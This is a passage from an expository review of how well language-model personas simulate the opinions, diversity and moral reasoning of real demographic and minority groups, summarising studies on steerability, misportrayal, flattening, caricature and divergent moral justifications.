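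Extra attributes may weaken each one's influence. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared a model's internal activity as it answered for different personas. For one large Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 when they had only an age and a gender to less than 6 when they had the fullest descriptions. However, internal distance is an indirect measure of how people would answer. Park and colleagues found that long interviews made simulations more accurate, so real information about a person's views may help even if a longer list of attributes doesn't.

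The same narrowing that exaggerates some differences between groups can erase others. Suppose 90% of one group and 70% of another think the storyteller is in the wrong. A model that always gives each group's most common answer will have everyone in both groups say so, which reduces a real gap of 20 points to zero. Differences grow when the majorities of two groups are on opposite sides, as they often are on partisan economic questions, and vanish when the majorities agree. This explanation fits both results, though neither team tested it.

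Moral minorities are often in the second situation, because they may disagree with the majority even within their own group. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that simulated populations converged on a single answer most strongly when that answer seemed to be the only proper one. Ziaei's study includes an extreme case, a question about whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Her most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 personas, and GPT-4o also answered 1 for all of its personas, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Few developers would want an assistant to defend the other answers. But if a model also gives every persona the same answer about caring for parents or observing a holy day, a larger quota of minority personas won't help.

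## Why some viewpoints are harder to simulate than others

A quota preserves a group's views only if the model simulates the group's members accurately, including how they differ from everyone else. Models do this much better for some groups than for others. Researchers use the term "steerability" for how far a model's output moves toward a persona's actual views when the model is given that persona.

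### Measuring steerability

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compare a model's answers with and without the persona:

steerability = (match with the group, given the persona) − (match with the group, without it)

A positive result means that the persona brought the model closer to the group, and a negative one means that it pushed the model away. On a five-point scale, the match is

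match = 1 − (average number of points the answers would have to move to fit the group's) ÷ 4

In one example, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment about politicians and women's bodies. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one rated it very offensive. Both groups had the same average rating, so a measure based on averages would have missed the wider spread among the women's ratings.

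Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B matched the men at 0.76 and the women at 0.64. A male persona raised the match with the men to 0.91, so steerability was about 0.15. A female persona raised the match with the women by less than 0.04, because the model then put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the view of the woman who was very offended. Eight people are too few to show anything about men and women in general, but researchers can average the same calculation over thousands of texts.

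### Possible causes

A model may be hard to steer toward a viewpoint for several reasons. A small church may have published little, so outsiders wrote most of the training text about it. A group may write mostly in a language that makes up a small part of the training data. Post-training may have rewarded answers that people with the viewpoint reject. A persona may also combine traits that seldom appear together in the training text, such as strict religious observance and support for easy divorce.

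These causes overlap, and few studies separate them. Researchers can study post-training most directly, by comparing models before and after it.

### Personas with unlikely combinations of traits

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They combined 60 stances from Pew surveys with labels such as liberal, white or female, and had seven models write statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's stance, and steerability is the percentage that did. GPT-4's judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators.

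On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward incongruous personas than congruous ones. The gap was widest for politics, where steerability was 75.9% for incongruous personas and 92.5% for congruous ones, and narrowest for gender, where it was 78.1% and 82.8%. The prompts stated the stance, so the models only had to express it in their own words, but they still sometimes wrote what a typical liberal or conservative would say.

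The models in this test, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with a 2026 frontier model. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But the mistakes concern many people, as 44.5% of the liberals and conservatives in the Pew data held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

The problem is worse for people who hold a minority view within a minority group. GPT-3.5 expressed the assigned stance in 83.5% of the statements it generated for incongruous political personas, meaning those whose stance is unusual for their group. Suppose a developer creates 100 personas from a religious community, and 30 of them reject its usual position on divorce. At that rate, only about 25 of the 30 would express that disagreement. A developer who checked only that the community was represented would miss the missing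 dissent.

If a persona describes someone only as a member of the community, the synthetic data could leave out many more dissenters, because nothing in that description leads the model to make the person disagree with the community.

### How post-training favours some groups

Post-training can improve a model's steerability more for some viewpoints than for others. In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama 2 models with only supervised fine-tuning expressed the assigned stance 81.1% of the time, compared with 90.3% for those trained with RLHF. The improvement was larger for stances associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men. The two sets of models had different training data, which may explain part of the difference.

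*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether naming a demographic group in the prompt helps models simulate that group's judgments. The researchers had nine models rate how polite or offensive texts were, then compared the results with ratings by Americans. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closer to those of white people than to those of Black or Asian people on both tasks. Naming the group didn't reliably correct this. It improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black people found a text, made no difference to GPT-4's, and made both models worse at predicting Black people's politeness ratings.

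Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 models in both base and post-trained versions and found that post-training is a likely source of the problem. With base models, a persona improved the average match for every gender, racial and educational group. With post-trained models, it improved the match for white people and men but reduced it for Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss was 0.087, for Black women's ratings of offensiveness.

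The next table shows how personas changed the post-trained models' ratings of offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real ratings compared with the overall average | Change in the model's ratings when given the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black people found the texts more offensive than average, but a Black persona made the models exaggerate the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female persona made the models' ratings noticeably higher. These errors look like the result of a stereotype about who takes offence.

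Base models were more steerable in this test but not more accurate overall. Without a persona, post-trained models matched people better than base models did, by 0.077, and adding a persona improved the base models' match by only 0.014 on average. Larger models also matched people better but were no more steerable. The tests covered ratings of short English texts, so they don't show whether the same groups are matched less well on moral questions.

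### Speaking a language without sharing its speakers' values

A developer who wants to simulate Indians might choose a model built in India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with six general ones, using surveys of Indian and American opinion.

The researchers first placed the models on a map of values based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. When the models answered in English without a persona, every Indian model was farther from the average Indian than the average American was.

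The researchers then used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. No model leaned significantly toward the Indian answers. For example, 30% of Indians thought military rule would be a very good way to govern their country and 17% thought it very bad. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Only 63% of Americans chose that answer, so the model missed Indian opinion and also exaggerated the American majority.

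Asking the models to answer as an average Indian, or asking in Hindi, hardly helped. On a scale from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian), these changes moved the Indian models by an average of 0.02 to 0.06. Results in a local language are also hard to interpret. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that several cultures can share one language, and that a model may do badly simply because it is weak in that language.

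Training on Indian languages sometimes even reduced knowledge of India. On questions about Indian etiquette that named only the country, Sarvam-M scored 35%, barely better than guessing, while the Mistral model it was built from scored 61%.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Several of the Indian models learned to follow instructions from English examples machine-translated into Hindi, and most of the earlier training data was web text written mainly by Westerners. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training a model on more text by Indians. If it is right, translating English persona data into Hindi would have the same problem.

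They also had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from a model. When one participant wrote about Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, as an American might have on the Fourth of July. Telling the model that it was helping an Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but it still described the food in phrases such as "spices that tell a story", a problem that a developer who only counted references to India would have missed.

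The study compares just two countries, and its Indian models are small, so larger ones may do better.

### Differences between groups and questions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets to test how well 45 models predict the answers of different populations. Their score compares a model with an equal split between the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the real answers ÷ equal split's distance from them)

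A perfect prediction scores 100 and an equal split scores zero. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Scores fell when the models had to predict a particular group's answers instead of the general population's. Across the five best models, they fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for politics, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ, so the fall is probably smaller on typical questions. Even so, the groups that were hardest to predict are those that matter most for preserving moral outlooks. The surveys included too few people to test combinations such as religious young women.

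Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, and lowered them where people are most divided. On a yes-or-no question, the change from improvement to decline would come at a split of roughly 76 to 24. A view held by one person in ten is therefore in the range where post-training improves scores, but a model can score well without ever expressing that view. Suppose people split 90 to 10 and a model gives the majority answer for everyone. Its distance from the real answers is 0.10, compared with 0.40 for an equal split, so it scores 75 even though it never gives the minority answer.

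The post-trained models in this test also stated percentages directly, which is usually easier for them than answering as individual people. Persona-based data could therefore be less accurate than the scores suggest.

Manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies were especially hard to simulate. On questionnaires about them, even the best models often predicted responses less accurately than an equal split across the answer options. Hu and colleagues think that training models to avoid objectionable answers may prevent them from simulating people who would give such answers.

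*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, on 382 differences between European groups and their national averages. The models gave 14% to 20% of the groups exactly the national figure, though some of this may be due to rounding. For the rest, they got the direction of the difference right 87% to 88% of the time. This is much better than the Korean personas described earlier, which got the direction right in fewer than half of comparisons. But the Claude models were estimating percentages, and an estimate in the right direction can still exaggerate the difference.

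*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that changing the demographic identity in a model's prompt had much less effect. Replacing the whole identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably toward the new group's real views. Racial attributes had the weakest effect. Differences in models and tasks could explain why these personas had so little influence, while those in Occhipinti and colleagues' study often had too much.

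### Inferring a group's values from consistent answers

Park and colleagues found real survey answers more useful than labels for simulating individuals, and such answers can also help a model simulate a whole group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave five models a group's real answers to five similar questions. Four of the models then predicted the group's other answers better than with a persona alone. With only a persona, the models overestimated Democrats' interest in books. On average, they predicted that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given title, compared with 33% of real Democrats.

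For many small groups, no such answers exist. Mahbub and colleagues infer them by a method called coherence maximization:

1. A program assigns random answers to a set of questions for one group, such as Nigerians.
2. The base model calculates how well each answer could be predicted from all the others. Together, these results give the set's coherence.
3. The program changes answers one at a time and keeps changes that increase coherence. Early on, it also keeps some that reduce it, to avoid settling too soon on a poor set.
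4. After several random starts, the most coherent set goes into a post-trained model's prompt as examples.

To test whether consistency caused the improvement, Mahbub and colleagues made other sets with as many correct answers but less consistency among them. They report that these sets lowered accuracy by about eight points on both survey datasets, but their detailed results for the international dataset show a drop closer to five.

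The method did not help with Nigeria, Russia or Brazil. In the United States, it helped with Democrats and Republicans but brought no significant gain for political independents. When a language model judge rated how representative the written replies were, the gain was largest for Republicans, whose score rose from 2.80 to 3.88 out of 5. Democrats already scored 4.75 without the examples.

Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to a lack of training text about some populations. That may explain the result for Nigeria, but Britain was also among the three countries for which the method was least accurate, and British text is plentiful. Independents may be hard to simulate because their views don't combine in predictable ways. Making simulated independents more consistent could make them less realistic, since simulated people's opinions already tend to fit together too neatly.

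The method is also poorly suited to simulating minority views within a group. Both survey tests count an answer as correct if it matches the group's most common answer, so a model could get a perfect score without ever reproducing a less common one.

A few real answers may help a lot. Mahbub and colleagues supplied Nigeria's true majority answers to the four questions on which the base model was least certain, then inferred the remaining answers again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. The experiment used a single random seed, so the result needs to be replicated. To preserve a dissenting view, a developer would need to ask the dissenters, because the majority's answers would steer the persona back toward the majority view.

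## Simulated members of minority groups compared with real ones

A persona can take the same stance as real group members without sounding like them. A simulated blind person may support the same immigration policy as many real blind people but bring up their blindness in ways that few of them would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, describe two faults in written answers. Misportrayal means a simulated group member sounds more like an outsider's idea of the group than like a real member. Flattening means simulated members differ from one another less than real members do.

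### Why training might distort a group

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to missing information about who wrote the training text. A blind person reviewing a restaurant may never mention being blind, so a model trained on the review can't connect it with blind people. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often written by someone else, such as a journalist or a relative. A model prompted to speak as a blind person may therefore draw more on text about blind people than on text by them.

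They trace flattening to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next. They argue that this rewards the likeliest answers and erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and white women.

The second argument is weaker than the first. Training with cross-entropy pushes base models to match the proportions in their data, and the narrowing described earlier came largely from post-training. The shortage of text by group members could also cause flattening. If most text that mentions non-binary people is about pronouns, a model that matches its data exactly will still simulate many non-binary people who talk about pronouns.

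### Comparing personas with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States to test both claims. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B) wrote 100 answers per question for each identity. Wizard Vicuna's training data left out moralising answers.

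One question asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Two more were about political topics on which the compared groups tend to differ. In other tasks, people of different races explained whether three messages were offensive, and people of different genders rewrote complaints in a positive way. All the answers were free text, and the researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" before comparing them.

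They used six measures of similarity, covering wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale. For one measure, they found the member's answer and the outsider's answer closest in meaning to each simulated answer, then tested which group's answers were closer on average. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions combined. The table shows how often the simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

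| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| White person | 23 | 15 |

Non-binary people and people with impaired vision were the only groups that the models misportrayed in most comparisons on both kinds of question. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The models misportrayed women and members of Generation Z in just over half of the political comparisons.

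The result for white people shows that misportrayal isn't confined to minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans rarely comment on their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. Non-binary and disabled people may instead be misportrayed because outsiders discuss them so often.

The researchers found no misportrayal in the annotation tasks, where identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. This is weak evidence that models can stand in for minority annotators. The toxicity task used only three messages, and Occhipinti and colleagues did find that Black personas exaggerated Black people's ratings of offensiveness.

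All four models gave less varied answers than real people did, for nearly every group and on almost every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When simulating non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". The scale results are not quite comparable, because people rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models', but the models' answers also varied less in wording and meaning.

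The evidence for misportrayal has two other weaknesses. Real members and outsiders often didn't differ significantly from each other, so it may matter very little in practice that the models' answers were closer to the outsiders'. Some participants also seem to have used a language model to write their answers. On the question about life in America, one of the researchers judged that six of the 100 outsiders imitating non-binary people had probably done so, compared with two of the non-binary participants. For women, it was eight of the outsiders and none of the women. The researchers had no reliable way to remove these answers. Even a few could make the outsiders look more like the models, especially on measures that search for the closest match, though they probably don't explain the whole pattern.

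### Names and temperature as remedies

Authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does, so Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually brought the simulated answers of Black men and women closer to those of real members, though not for Black men on Llama 2. The names had less effect for white men and women.

Names can't help with the two groups that the models misportrayed most consistently. No name indicates impaired vision, and names are a poor guide to non-binary identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) used unisex names for non-binary people but acknowledges that many non-binary people don't have unisex names and that many men and women do. Names can also introduce other stereotypes. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which Americans associated typically Black names with criminal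 records and lower social status. They recommend using a wide variety of names and adding other details about each person.

Raising the sampling temperature did little to reduce flattening. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers matched people's answers on a measure of unusual wording, but only because they had become incoherent. They were still less varied than people's answers on the other three measures.

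A developer who only wants more varied text may not need demographic labels. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the models short descriptions of people's lives, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal. The descriptions produced the widest range of answers with three of the four models, partly because the answers repeated the details.

### Measuring caricature without human answers

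Recruiting members of every group is expensive. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require them. It defines a caricature as an answer that is both distinctive and exaggerated. Distinctiveness alone is acceptable, because real groups differ on some subjects.

To measure distinctiveness, they have GPT-4 write 100 answers as a persona and 100 as an unspecified "person", then train a program to tell them apart. If the program does no better than chance, the persona can't be a caricature. To measure exaggeration, they collect two sets of typical words, one from text the persona writes when given no topic and the other from text an unspecified person writes about the topic. They then calculate how far an answer leans toward the persona's words and away from the topic's:

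exaggeration = (answer's lean − lean of text with only a topic) ÷ (lean of text with only a persona − lean of text with only a topic)

A score of 0 means the answer focuses on the topic as much as one from a persona with no specified identity. A score of 1 means it focuses on the persona's identity as much as an answer given with no topic. For example, when GPT-4 wrote online comments about computers and electronics, the persona with no specified identity discussed the products, but the non-binary persona discussed identity.

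Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in simulated forum posts and interviews, and found that all of them were distinctive. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The list was similar for the interviews, with 80-year-olds in place of Black people. Men and women had the lowest exaggeration scores. Asian personas also scored fairly low, which surprised the researchers.

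Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most caricature. Exaggeration fell as the researchers made the health topic progressively more specific. A developer writing training prompts would therefore probably do better to ask "Should I move my mother into my house now that she can't live alone?" than "What do you think about family?"

The method can miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women praised vacuum cleaners, but their answers scored low because their comments stayed on the subject and the stereotype was already present when the prompt gave no topic. The method can also penalise accurate answers, since it has no data on how often real members of a group mention their identity. For example, a devout person asked about marriage may well talk mainly about faith.

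### What later tests found

Newer models still have these problems. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five openly available models describe themselves as people from 15 combinations of race and gender. The descriptions of non-binary people were the least varied, and those of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people also scored poorly. Black personas often mentioned resilience, and Middle Eastern personas often mentioned faith. Some Hispanic personas answered English questions in another language. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was among the worst.

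However, personas that used stereotyped language didn't necessarily give less accurate opinions. When Lutz and colleagues compared the personas' survey answers with those of real Americans, Black personas matched most closely and white personas least closely. The survey data didn't cover non-binary or Middle Eastern people, two of the groups whose self-descriptions were most stereotyped, so the comparison couldn't assess the accuracy of those personas.

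Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two sizes of Llama 3 and two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, on questions from American and international surveys. They measured how much of the variation in answers could be explained by the group a person belonged to. Political outlook explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. The larger models exaggerated the influence of group membership at least as much as the smallest model did.

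To see how large that difference is in a simplified case, suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question. If 56% of one group and 44% of the other say yes, group membership explains about 1.5% of the variation in answers. For it to explain 67%, about 91% of one group and 9% of the other would have to say yes. The share of each group that disagrees with its majority would fall from 44% to 9%, so in this case exaggerating the difference between the groups also reduces the variety of answers within each.

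Models also have difficulty simulating people who belong to several groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that, across eight models, the error for a combination of two attributes followed the error for one of them rather than the sum of both. The models tended to give political party the most weight, so a simulated Black conservative may sound like any other conservative. That would remove the differences within groups that Wang and colleagues were worried about.

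*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared human and model answers for Bangladeshi personas defined by religion, gender or politics, and people rated the human answers higher in every category. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) assigned personas with impaired vision to models that can process images. The personas changed the answers only when the models already had the relevant knowledge, such as which colours a colour-blind person confuses, and never changed what the models could detect in the images. Some of the study's comparison groups had only four people, and it tested perception rather than opinions.

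### Are simulated people worse than outsiders?

Models may stereotype groups more than outsiders do. Wang and colleagues asked whether models resemble outsiders imitating a group, and in their data, the models' answers differed more from group to group than the outsiders' answers did.

Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people abstract art and inkblots, which have no established political meaning. Some said what the images brought to mind, and others guessed what members of a group would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks. The researchers then tested whether a program could identify the group from the words alone.

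For Democrats and Republicans, it was right 49.3% of the time with people's own answers (no better than chance), 65.0% with people's guesses about the two parties, and 90.4% with GPT-4o mini's guesses. The model's guesses didn't resemble exaggerated versions of the real differences.

When GPT-4o mini instead answered as a Democrat or a Republican, the two personas were as hard to tell apart as real Democrats and Republicans (50.5%). But its answers were much less varied than people's at every temperature tested. Asking a model to speak as a group member might avoid some of the stereotypes that appear when it describes the group, but it doesn't make its answers as varied as real members' answers. Any reduction in stereotyping is also limited, since Llama's personas were easier to tell apart than real people, and both models' extroverts and introverts were clearly distinguishable.

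### Whether the errors can be corrected

Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic, treating bias and lack of diversity as measurable errors that researchers can reduce. They define bias as systematic inaccuracy about a particular group. Adding members of a neglected group doesn't ensure that they differ from one another, so a developer has to measure differences within each group separately from the number of groups included.

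They also argue that researchers should judge a stereotype by whether it makes a simulation less accurate. About 90% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies were men in 2024, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women would be wrong. Simulating American pharmacists as mostly men would also be wrong, because 60% are now women. By this standard, counting stereotyped words or measuring exaggeration is only a first check, and researchers still need to compare the results with real people.

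They propose remedies including interviews, base models and further training on human answers. They concede that evidence on base models is mixed, and for now they recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory research. Generating training data is more demanding than either of those uses.

### Training or labels?

Wang and colleagues expect both faults to persist as long as developers train models on ordinary web text with the usual objective. They make no such claim about models trained on data that records who wrote each text. But their experiment with names suggests that training isn't the only cause, since the same model answered more like real Black Americans when a name replaced the label. Lutz and colleagues reduced stereotyping by presenting the same label as an answer the person had given in an interview.

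The lack of information in labels can't be the whole explanation either. It limits how well anyone could predict an individual's answers, but a model given only each person's party could still reproduce a real split of 56 to 44 across many simulated people. If it produces 91 to 9, it has learned too strong an association between party and opinion.

Park and colleagues' interview study comes closest to separating the two causes. Replacing labels with interviews and survey answers roughly halved most of the distortions. Training a model on real people's answers helped much less when the model still worked from labels. Zhao and colleagues also report that stereotypes persisted after they trained models on their participants' answers. Better descriptions seem to help more than better training, but Park and colleagues' comparison uses two different models and has no results for non-binary or blind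 people. Even with the full descriptions, the simulated people were only slightly closer to the real person than to a demographic guess.

Misportrayal most plausibly occurs because the model learns misleading associations with a group's label during training, and a short persona gives it little else to use. Flattening is probably due more to post-training, and a better persona description reduces it but does not eliminate it.

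A longer description helps only if its contents are accurate. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people who scored high on psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Some models made more of these people non-binary or otherwise LGBTQ+, though the paper found no support for this link in earlier research. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed personas in simulated social networks and found that instructions about how each persona should behave polarised the network more than demographic labels did. Correcting the overall mix of personalities doesn't solve the problem either. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that brought a set of personas about 32% closer to the real distribution of personality traits, but concludes that the method did not address misportrayal or flattening.

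## Whether simulated personas give the reasons people give

A simulated person can give the same verdict as a real one for reasons the real person would reject. A developer who checks only the verdicts will miss this. A model trained on the written replies also learns the reasons and may apply them to cases the data didn't cover.

### Two people who refuse the same job

Suppose an army contractor offers the mechanic from the invented example a job repairing trucks that carry artillery shells. He refuses because his church teaches that God forbids its members to take part in war. His business partner, who isn't religious, refuses because the shells will kill civilians. They take the same stance on this job, but their reasons could lead them to different stances if the case changed.

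| Job | Mechanic (religious duty) | Partner (concern about harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trucks that carry shells | Refuses | Refuses |
| Repairing a system that shoots down rockets aimed at a city | Refuses | Accepts |
| Repairing the shell trucks after his church decides that members may do such work | Accepts | Refuses |

The second job saves lives, which answers the partner's objection but not the mechanic's. In the third case, the mechanic no longer has a reason to refuse, but the partner's objection still applies because the shells are as deadly as before.

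Suppose a model, answering as the mechanic, refuses the first job because the shells will kill civilians. The refusal is right, so the example passes any check on stances. But a model that learns to connect Mennonites with this reason might have him accept the second job and refuse the third, and be wrong both times. It would have learned a religious pacifism that accepts any weapon that saves lives, a view that neither man holds and perhaps nobody in the mechanic's church does.

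People's stated reasons are an imperfect standard, because people often have several reasons at once and sometimes find a justification only after they decide. A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it produced its answer. But a model trained on these explanations learns from them whether or not they reflect how the answers were produced.

### Agreement on verdicts without agreement on grounds

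*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of people's and models' reasons, though the models had no personas. Seven models judged 500 short moral cases from ETHICS, an established test set, and three people from a pool of five judged each case. For 300 of the cases, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists.

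Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another. The models' reasons matched people's less well. In 100 cases, someone gives an excuse for not doing their duty. In one, a driver claims not to have to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people labelled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models labelled it morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft rather than about whether it excused the driver from paying.

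Across the 100 excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the models chose "morally wrong" 56% to 57% of the time. When people named a moral principle in these cases, it was most often promise-keeping (27%). The models chose promise-keeping much less often and favoured harm, respect and justice. This difference could affect how the models judge new cases, because a promise can bind someone even when breaking it would hurt nobody. A model that classes broken promises as wrong only because of the harm they do would miss such cases.

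Machidon and colleagues also measured how far two judges' reasons for the same case overlapped:

overlap = (principles that both chose) ÷ (principles that either chose)

If one judge chooses harm and respect and the other chooses harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third.

| Pairs of judges | Everyday wrongs | Excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
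| Two of the three strongest models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A model's reasons differed from a person's only slightly more than two people's reasons differed from each other. The close agreement among models from three companies is more worrying. People who reach the same verdict evidently have a wider range of reasons than these models give by default, and a developer would need personas to restore that range.

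The five annotators had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, and the comparison treats them as one group, so it can't show whether models would give the reasons a minority would give.

Models' main problem is probably not ignorance of moral reasons. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, then compared them with checklists written by professional philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. When the same models discussed the dilemmas instead, they covered 68% to 72%.

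A language model decided which points matched, and even a very small Llama model covered 81%, so the test may be easy. But models can clearly list more reasons than they normally offer. A model playing the mechanic also has to pick out the reasons he holds, and the philosophers' checklists don't record who holds which reason.

### What people and personas think of a whistleblower

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested personas with a story from an earlier German study. In the story, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that patients never received, and either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Participants rated the doctor's moral character and likely motives on a six-point scale. One group of 125 people read the story as a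 recent event in their own team, and another group of 742 read it as something they had heard about later.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same stories while playing German personas, each with an age, a gender and a student status. Each model answered as 200 personas for every version of the story. The table shows how ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, in the version of the story that the 125 people read.

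| Rating | Change among people | Changes across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the doctor more highly for reporting the fraud. But reporting did not make people think the doctor wanted to help others more, and it made them suspect more hostility towards the colleague. All five models rated the doctor who reported as wanting to help others more, and three also rated the doctor as less hostile. Suspected hostility also lowered people's ratings of the doctor's character, but it had a smaller effect on the ratings from four of the models.

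People in a community that prizes loyalty might approve of the report and still distrust the person who made it. Data from these models would probably show the approval but leave out much of the distrust.

The personas made very little difference to the models' ratings. A gap of almost 16 years in age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. Student status mattered about as little. Age may hardly matter to real people's ratings either, but Wu and Dreher couldn't check because the published human data doesn't include individual ages. The test also used very thin personas, which contained nothing about religion, politics or values.

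The study measured the motives participants saw in someone else, which are not quite the same as the reasons for their own verdicts. The models gave only numbers, so nobody could compare their arguments with people's.

### The same style of argument in every dilemma

Models may also argue in the same style whatever the question. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified moral arguments using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages. People argue from punishment and self-interest at the first two stages, from other people's expectations and social rules at the next two, and from abstract principles such as universal rights at the last two.

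The researchers collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and the theft of food. Language models then assigned each response to a stage of moral reasoning. They placed 86% at the last two stages, where earlier research places only about 20% of people. Only 10% of the responses were at stage four, the most common stage among adults. The average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas.

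In the study's only role-play, the models answered as a moral philosopher, which didn't significantly change the stage. A philosopher would probably argue from principles anyway, so the result doesn't show how the models would argue as a mechanic. If they also argue from principles in other personas, a simulated mechanic might talk about universal human dignity when the real one would cite his church's teaching or what his neighbours expect of him.

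Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Two responses at the same stage of Kohlberg's theory of moral development can give quite different reasons, since arguments from a right to life and a right to property may both count as stage five. No people answered the dilemmas for the study. The researchers acknowledge that psychologists dispute the theory, that its highest stages resemble what post-training rewards, and that human readers still need to check the classifications.

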